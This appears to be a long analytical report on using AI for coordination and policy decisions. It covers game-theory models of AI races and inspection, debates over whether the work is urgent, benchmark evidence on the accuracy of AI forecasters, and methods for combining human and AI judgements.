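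The agreement could therefore survive even if inspectors missed more than half of all cheating. But if a country that raced alone could expect 20 instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch more than three quarters of the cheating. Governments that expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the world will need much better inspection than governments that expect a modest commercial lead.

**A shared belief that racing is disastrous** can also change the result. Suppose both governments come to believe that any race, even by one country, will lower each country's payoff by 3. If the other country pauses, racing is now worth 7 and pausing is worth 8. If the other country races, racing is worth 1 and pausing is worth −1. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does, as in RAND's model when haste is harmful enough. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks the chance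 that B will pause is more than two-thirds.

A forecast that convinces only A changes nothing here, because B still sees the original table and races, and A, knowing this, races too. Pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if a second racer makes matters much worse. If one racer lowers each country's payoff by 3 but two racers lower it by 7, A gets −3 by joining B's race and −1 by staying out. Officials who think "they're building it anyway, so our joining changes little" will not believe that a second racer does that much extra harm.

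Supporters can accept all of this about forecasts, because they also want tools for coordination. Verification works by reducing what a government can expect to gain by cheating, even if neither government changes its mind about the danger.

They can also question whether decision-makers actually see the danger. The American and Chinese governments, which rejected a slowdown in September, may really believe the risk is small. If so, a forecaster that both trusted could change their minds. Their public statements can't show what they believe, because a government that intends to race has a reason to play down the danger either way.

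The reply is weaker against Kapoor and Narayanan's point about gridlock. An AI system might draft a compromise that every faction in a legislature prefers to the status quo, but a committee chair who benefits from delay could still refuse to schedule a vote.

### The first users may entrench themselves

One commenter on Vaintrob's post worries about tools that work as intended. Governments would probably get a major new system for strategic analysis before the public did. An authoritarian-leaning government could use its superior insight to capture power permanently. It wouldn't need to mislead its citizens with the system, and they might never learn that it existed.

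Better judgement could help a president defy a court ruling. Suppose the president needs three senior officials to go along, and of the ten candidates, six would help and four would expose the plan. A president who picked three at random would avoid all four only one time in six and might well decide not to try, so the president's ignorance helps protect the court. With a tool that made each choice 95 per cent safe, the chance of picking three who would help would rise to about 86 per cent.

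*How AI Fails Us*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, argues that the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outperform people at more and more tasks, tends to concentrate resources and decisions in the hands of an engineering elite. It recommends that funders instead support cooperative projects, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy programme. This objection to centralised AI is compatible with many of the deliberation tools that supporters favour.

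In the forum discussion, Vaintrob agrees that a good outcome depends on who can access the tools and who adopts them, as well as on how they are designed. Another reply suggests that the tools may also help people counter their misuse. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one with a desired set of properties, which gives defenders an advantage. If a few parties use coordination tools to collude at everyone else's expense, the others also have a strong incentive to stop them, though they must anticipate the collusion and organise to do so.

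These defences work best against actions taken in public. An opposition party with a good AI analyst could examine a 900-page bill overnight and find the clause that lets the president dismiss judges, but it couldn't see the president's private questions about which officials are loyal. By the same reply's own account, schemers can disguise what they are doing, defenders may not know what to look for, and whoever has more computing power may keep an advantage.

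Refusing to build such tools in public wouldn't stop a government from building its own, but it might slow that government down if its engineers would otherwise have borrowed from the public work. The objection is therefore most serious for systems that give one office private strategic advice, and much less serious for tools that everyone can use and inspect.

### There may be no closing window

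Kapoor and Narayanan give the best-known argument against the need to hurry. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can and should remain in control of it throughout.

Their reasoning depends on separating stages that each have their own speed limits. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns these into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and after that people and organisations still have to adapt how they work. A model that forecasts elections well is an invention. A foreign ministry would still need a secure product built around it, a decision to buy that product, and new procedures for when an ambassador must consult it and who is responsible for a bad forecast.

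Narayanan thinks software engineering, where AI adoption has been fastest, already supports this account. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with Yascha Mounk, he divides the job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most of the code, yet employment of software engineers is still growing. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, the job would still take two-thirds as long as before. But Narayanan says the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved.

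Institutions have also adapted to powerful tools before. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs anyone can download have been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Attackers could use these programs, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the programs to find and fix the flaws first. If AI follows the same course, people will have many years to try tools for collective decisions and keep the good ones, so a few months' head start would matter very little.

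In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes future impacts unlike past ones, and gives self-improving AI as a possible cause. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect a laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In August, *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, summarised early evidence from two case studies as showing that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are weak evidence for forecasting an ability that is changing this quickly.

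Mounk objects in the interview that people may not keep the parts of the job that humans now do. Companies designed around AI from the start might hand much of the deciding and checking to AI within three, five or ten years. AI developers also face unusually few of the obstacles that slow everyone else, because they build the product and are among its first users. A foreign ministry could take a decade to adopt a forecasting tool, while an AI laboratory adopts a new research agent in a week.

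Slow diffusion can therefore be a reason to start early. It protects people only if it slows the dangers at least as much as the defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say it doesn't slow misuse. A criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital without waiting for an organisation to change its procedures. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose criticism Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't foresee.

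Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to Thompson is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It requires governments to build early-warning systems, coordinate their agencies and spread information quickly. In their view, the US government does these things badly. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan adds that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media and need to become faster.

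Tools that help officials notice a problem and agree on a response would serve that purpose. Someone who accepts everything in *AI as Normal Technology* could therefore still want many of these tools, and would mainly reject the claim that they must be ready by some deadline.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could at least partly answer.

| Question | Answer that favours the doubters | Answer that favours an early effort |
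|---|---|---|
| Will AI change how institutions make decisions before it can do most AI research? | No, very capable AI will arrive first | Yes, and early changes will affect how people handle later ones |
| Do rival governments already agree about how dangerous a race is? | Yes, and they race anyway | No, and a trusted forecast could change what they do |
| Can inspectors catch enough secret AI development to make cheating unprofitable? | No, the prize is too large or the work too easy to hide | Yes, and better tools would catch more of it |
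| If many groups have the tools, can they detect and block a power grab? | No, the first or best-equipped user keeps the advantage | Yes, because defenders can check what others propose |
| Do institutions adapt as fast as the dangers grow? | Yes, because AI spreads slowly | No, because developers and attackers move faster than governments |

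## How accurate AI forecasts are and where they fail

A government might act on an AI forecast of the consequences of an AI race, but only if it trusts the forecaster. Forecasters earn trust by answering many questions whose outcomes other people can check. AI systems now have such a record, and on questions about the next few months they do about as well as the best human forecasters. Decisions about AI mostly depend on other kinds of questions, and there is much less evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are on those.

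### The human standard

The standard for human forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of its volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The project also experimented with training some volunteers, putting some in teams and promoting the best.

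The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. It improved Brier scores by roughly 6 to 11 per cent. Teams that shared information and discussed their reasons were more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project moved roughly the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. In 2015 Mellers and colleagues reported that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

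According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI forecasting company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the AI forecasts are as good, an official can ask hundreds of questions that nobody would have paid a human team to answer.

### From question to probability

Suppose the official asks whether a rival government will approve a very large data centre before July. A typical system might work like this:

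1. **Sub-questions.** A language model breaks the question up. Has the developer applied? Who decides? How long did earlier approvals take?
2. **Research.** The system writes search queries, reads the results and discards anything out of date or irrelevant.
3. **Outside view.** It looks for a base rate. If 12 of 40 similar applications won approval in the same amount of time, it starts at 30 per cent.
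4. **Inside view.** It adjusts for the details of this case, such as a minister's promise to decide by June.
5. **Several forecasts.** Different models, or repeated runs of one model, each give a probability: say 28, 35, 38, 41 and 70 per cent.
6. **Aggregation.** The system takes the median, which is 38 per cent. The average would have been 42, because the stray 70 pulls it up.

Real systems vary these steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the British startup Cassi's system, in which another model examines the reasoning behind the separate forecasts before producing a final number. The bot that won a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus wrote separate outside-view and inside-view reports, then combined five forecasts from three models.

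Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which search once, run one prompt five times and combine the answers. One of them came second in that tournament, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the software built around it. In spring 2026 none of its bots reached the top ten, so that software may now matter more than it did.

Developers can also test a system on past events, but Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the system can get the answers from its training data or its searches. The contests below mostly avoid this problem because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet.

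### The contests of 2025 and 2026

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' answers.

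The score takes the probability that each team gave the actual outcome, divides the bots' probability by the professionals', and multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the professionals gave the outcome 60 per cent and the bots gave it 49 per cent, the bots score about −20. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistical uncertainty | Professionals who beat every bot |
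|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval from −28.63 to −11.41 | 10 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 | 9 of 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No significant difference (p = 0.935) | 4 of 10 |

Professional forecasters no longer have a large lead over AI systems. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems might pass its professionals by mid-2027, and within months a team of the best bots was nearly level with them. But the comparisons are small, covering 93 shared questions in 2025 and 99 in spring 2026. Metaculus cautions that the spring result doesn't establish a tie, and the data are still consistent with a human lead of almost five points. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions that spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

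Adding more bots to a team doesn't always help. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best.

In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of human and machine entrants and questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The cup is a weaker test than the team comparisons, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Its scoring also rewards entrants for staying close to the right answer for longest, which favours machines because they can update their forecasts day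 and night.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes the improvement in AI forecasts to AI's ability to do research that would take people too long, so that they often rely on judgement instead. For one question in a forecasting cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDFs. The writer also finds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, put too much weight on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

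The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. If the top system, Cassi's, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time.

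The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, so it compared people and machines that had answered different questions. It adjusted statistically for the questions' difficulty, but said this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

### Copying the market

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, the prompt includes the price or crowd forecast from ten days before the entrant's answer is due, and an entrant could do quite well by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the matter. It also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although discussion is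 an essential part of their method.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any entrant had beaten the market price. Of 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With that many entrants, a few will look good by luck, and once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with average squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's. Each result would be significant if tested alone, and Dominus thinks it is fair to read them that way because others had singled out these two before the analysis.

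Dominus describes this as failing to beat the price that entrants were shown, which is a little too harsh. Entrants were scored against the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants can use tools and outside information. Even so, 75 per cent of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown.

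On ForecastBench's 100-point index, where answering 50 per cent every time scores 50, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

These results don't contradict the institute's claim of parity, because the superforecasters saw market prices too. The institute had already disclosed that access to the price helps, and Dominus mainly objects to how other people repeat the claim.

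Some AI forecasters seem to make money trading in markets. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6 per cent between June and September 2026, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. It is hard to tell how much of this was luck without knowing how many similar traders lost money.

Most policy questions that officials face have no market price for an AI system to draw on. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and according to its explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If nobody is trading on whether a treaty will hold, the system has no price to use. The Metaculus comparisons are better evidence of how AI performs on such questions, although the bots could still look up prices elsewhere.

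### Looking further ahead

Forecasters who look years ahead have few results to learn from. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) adds that short-range forecasting may teach them the wrong habits. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next three months but may mislead forecasters about the next twenty years. Metaculus includes a similar rule in the prompt for its own bots, telling them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

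*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete over hundreds of turns, so that forecasts could be checked sooner. Nine AI models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast its later state. Their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for 30 turns ahead, 0.287 for 150 turns ahead and 0.264 for 210 turns ahead. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at 150 and 210 turns.

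The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. In a related analysis of the civilisations' treasuries, the models gave low estimates that the true figure should have fallen below only 10 per cent of the time. At the longest ranges, about half of the outcomes fell below them. An official who relied on such forecasts would badly underestimate the chance of a collapse. The game is much simpler than politics, and newer models may do better, but no comparable record of AI forecasts over several years exists yet.

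AI progress is particularly hard to forecast, even over short periods. According to a November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one in that time.

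Experts disagree about what these misses mean. Some point out that events with a 5 per cent chance should still happen 5 per cent of the time. Different AI abilities also tend to advance together, so a long list of misses may be one mistake repeated across many questions. Others think the usual method of starting from past frequencies works badly for AI progress, and that reasoning from broad trends, such as the gains from more computing power, works better. If they are right, AI forecasts will be least reliable on AI progress, the subject that matters most here.

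### When a correct forecast gives bad advice

Short-range forecasts can warn officials of imminent events. To choose a policy, officials also need to know what each option would lead to, and there are two ways to ask for that kind of forecast.

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event given that another happens, such as the probability of a serious AI accident next year given that the government orders emergency inspections of AI companies. A *causal forecast* is a prediction of what would happen if somebody ordered the inspections regardless of the circumstances. The two forecasts differ when some other factor affects both the policy and the outcome.

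Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios for the next year. AI systems are very dangerous in 200 of them and less dangerous in the other 800. Governments tend to order inspections when they see danger, so they order them in 160 of the 200 dangerous scenarios and only 80 of the 800 safer ones. Suppose also that inspections always halve the risk of an accident.

| | Accidents with inspections | Accidents without inspections |
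|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous systems | 40 of 160 (25%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Less dangerous systems | 4 of 80 (5%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| All scenarios | 44 of 240 (18%) | 92 of 760 (12%) |

Suppose inspections halve the risk of an accident, but governments mostly order them when the systems are already dangerous. A perfect conditional forecaster could then report an 18 per cent chance of an accident if the government orders inspections and 12 per cent if it doesn't. A minister who read those figures might cancel the inspections and so double the risk.

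A causal forecast uses the same mix of high and low danger for both options. If the government always ordered inspections, the chance of an accident would be 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 per cent. If it never did, the chance would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 per cent, so the minister should order inspections.

In principle, an AI system could do this calculation on a large scale. The experts Alexander interviewed suggest building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones, each for a different combination of possible common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, although Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the system leaves out an important common cause, and users couldn't detect the omission from the resulting number.

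Little public evidence supports even ordinary conditional forecasts by AI. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on normal ones. In November 2026, the institute's experts thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a better test. Cassi, a company that already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, disagrees and is confident in its own, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* (2026).

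Causal forecasts normally can't be scored, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. In a game, researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues did this by switching a civilisation's government to a republic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 when the researchers used conditional wording but changed nothing in the game. When they did change the government, its score rose to 0.360, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 per cent. This was a small pilot with one older model, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

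The most encouraging results come from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans for studies and asked them to predict the results. All the studies' findings came out after the models' training data ended. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, so a common cause of treatment and outcome can't explain the difference between the groups. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

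The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ. If it is 15 points on a test, 0.053 of it is less than one point.) Many of the effects were small, so simple guesses also came close. The model's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The ranges the models gave were also a fairly good guide to how wrong their forecasts were likely to be, with wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

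This is evidence of skill at causal questions, and officials could use the models' forecasts when they choose a school or welfare programme before anyone has run a trial. But Vivalt didn't compare the models with human experts on the same questions. A treaty to limit AI training is also very different from a school programme, because rival governments would react to it and its effects might take years to appear.

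### Letting the models confer

Discussion helped the Good Judgment Project's teams, so it might help AI forecasters too. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Models in groups of three first made separate forecasts. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and could revise its own. The researchers compared each group's median forecast before and after the revisions.

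When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked as a group and all had the same information, discussion reduced the error by about 4 per cent. This raised the probability that a group typically gave to the actual outcome from about 61 to 62 per cent. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve, and if anything got slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies may share the same mistakes and so gain little from discussion.

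The improvement is small, and the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.017, but this was one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a value below 0.0125. The experiment also couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling what they know. In some groups, the researchers gave each model different facts, but those facts did not improve forecasts even before the discussion.

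### A test on real decisions

Good Judgment has proposed an open contest on questions that public and private decision-makers nominate, covering different subjects and time ranges. These questions would be more relevant than ones about sports results and share prices, but the contest would still mostly test whether forecasters can predict events. To show that AI forecasts are useful for high-stakes policy, a test would also need to check forecasts about the policy options.

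Suppose a government plans to audit hospitals that use AI, but can't audit them all at once. Before it starts, an AI system and the government's advisers each predict how many serious errors the hospitals will make over the next two years, with and without an audit. The government draws lots to decide which hospitals it audits first. Two years later, the difference in serious errors between the audited hospitals and those not yet audited shows whose prediction of the audits' effect was closer.

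One such result could be luck. If the AI system beat the advisers across several dozen decisions like this, with no market price to copy, and if rare disasters happened about as often as it forecast, officials would have good reason to consult it before choosing a policy. They can't choose at random whether to sign a treaty with a rival power just to test the system, so they would still have to judge whether its skill at smaller decisions carries over to that one.

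## Combining human and AI judgement

An official who consults both an AI system and human advisers has to decide what to do when they disagree. The official can follow whichever has the better record, or combine their judgements in the hope that they'll correct each other's mistakes. Whether combining them works depends on how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

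In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error makes another's no more likely. Condorcet's *jury theorem* states that the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the panel grows.

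If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78 per cent of the time. With nine such judges, it is right about 90 per cent of the time.

Without independence, most of this gain can disappear. If three advisers all believe the same mistaken report, their three wrong votes come from a single mistake. *Error correlation* measures how far different judges are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. If the average correlation between pairs of judges is r, a panel of N judges is worth about

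N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judges. The formula comes from averaging errors. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by this smaller number. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same number as an approximation for majority votes.

At a correlation of 0.2, three judges count as 3/1.4, or about 2.1, independent judges. At 0.77, they count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2. The total can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.77 a hundred judges would count as only about 1.3.

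### AI models often fail together

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from Metaculus, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the models. Although three different companies built them, consulting all three was little better than consulting one. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters.

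The real difference between models and people is probably smaller, because Spiro defines an error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose two perfect forecasters both give an event its true probability of 60 per cent, and it doesn't happen. Both have an error of 0.6, purely by chance. Human forecasters scored this way would also share this chance error.

Newer models don't seem much more independent. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measured the distance between models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave closely matching probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. These distances don't provide a new value of r, and none of the studies here gives one for the strongest forecasting systems of late 2026.

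There is some reason to expect the problem to persist. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

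Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't help much when the models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rougher method, Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six independent judges on the same tasks.

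*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more recent example. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

An official should therefore be careful about trusting a unanimous panel. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 of them are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases. If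 a panel splits much less often than that, either the questions are easy or the advisers may be making the same mistakes.

### Choosing a useful mixture

The squared error of an average probability forecast equals the individual forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60 per cent, another gives it 90 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75 per cent, has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower than the forecasters' average but higher than the better forecaster's error.

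*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models' errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be more useful because it makes different errors. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate alone, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers, who work at a forecasting company, treat the exact sizes of these effects as only indicative.

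Past results can also help set the weights. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On 94 new questions, a simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, and weights learned from older questions lowered it to 0.241. Those weights tended to favour models with unusual errors over models with good records. But the models couldn't search for news, and 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50 per cent.

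Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that a weighted pair of weaker AI forecasters could match or beat the strongest one in 11 of 16 comparison groups. Adding more models didn't reliably help. Each group had about 70 pairs to choose from on average, so a few of these successes may be luck.

### Advice or a separate vote

Adding people to a panel of AIs might help because the AIs tend to make similar errors and people make different ones, but the early evidence was discouraging. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed much better results. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but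 adding people tended to make results worse when the AI was more accurate.

AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The method of combining judgements matters too. Most research has been on *AI-as-advisor*, in which the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides. The person has to know when to trust the advice, which is hardest on the questions where they most need help.

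Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an alternative, the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

This amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only if the first person and the AI disagree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI-as-advisor on ten datasets, for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. It was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

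The improvement came from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was right, the independent tie-breaker sided with it 71 per cent of the time, while people who saw its advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. The tie-breaker was worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, doing so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who had already made up their minds. The tree still performed better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

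The table applies these rates to 100 typical cases. The person and the AI disagree in 34 of them. The AI is right in 21 of those and the person is right in 13.

| Who decides | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the person is right (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person alone | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| AI-as-advisor | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
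| AI alone | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On average, the tree beat AI-as-advisor but only equalled the AI working alone. The tree widened the lead over the AI on tasks where advised people already outperformed it, and narrowed the gap on tasks where they did worse.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree from judgements that people had already made, so they haven't shown how well it works when the second person knows that a colleague and an AI disagree. The tree also costs more, because it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. An organisation could save money by having junior staff judge first and using its experts only to break ties. In the simulations, when the least accurate third of people judged first and someone from the most accurate third broke ties, accuracy was 17 points higher than when the least accurate third took advice from an AI.

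Explaining the AI's reasoning to the person didn't remove the tree's advantage. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 setups in which an AI advised a person and gave explanations or similar help, and the tree was more accurate than 11 of them. It was less accurate than three, all in a task where people identified fake hotel reviews. People working alone on that task were right only 51 per cent of the time.

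### When people make the AI less accurate

Comparing the tree with the AI alone shows when human votes are worth having. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The two methods give different answers only when both people disagree with the AI. This happens in two ways:

- Both people are right and the AI is wrong, with probability h²(1 − a).
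- Both people are wrong and the AI is right, with probability (1 − h)²a.

The tree is more accurate only if the first is more likely than the second. Rearranging h²(1 − a) > (1 − h)²a gives

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

For people who are right 70 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5 per cent. The tree raises accuracy from 80 to 82.6 per cent with an AI below that limit, but lowers it from 90 to 86.8 per cent with an AI above it. The limit is 69 per cent for people who are right 60 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent for people who are right 80 per cent of the time.

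The limit may be lower in practice because people and AI often find the same cases hard. In the average figures above, people alone were right about 69 per cent of the time and the AI 77 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the tree should have been right about 81 per cent of the time. It reached only about 77 per cent, which suggests that shared errors eliminated the expected gain.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) shows what can happen once AI passes the limit. It describes a forecasting tournament on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Before the outcomes were known, AI models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors predicted which projects would raise more. Csaszar and colleagues scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match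 and 0 is no better than chance.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and the best human, one of the investors, scored 0.45. Their combined rankings scored 0.67, so adding the human's ranking made the model's less accurate. Combining two strong models produced 0.77, but that small gain could easily be due to chance.

The formula would have predicted a similar loss. Gemini ordered about 79 per cent of project pairs correctly, compared with about 60 per cent for the best human. When humans are 60 per cent accurate, the tree stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes 69 per cent.

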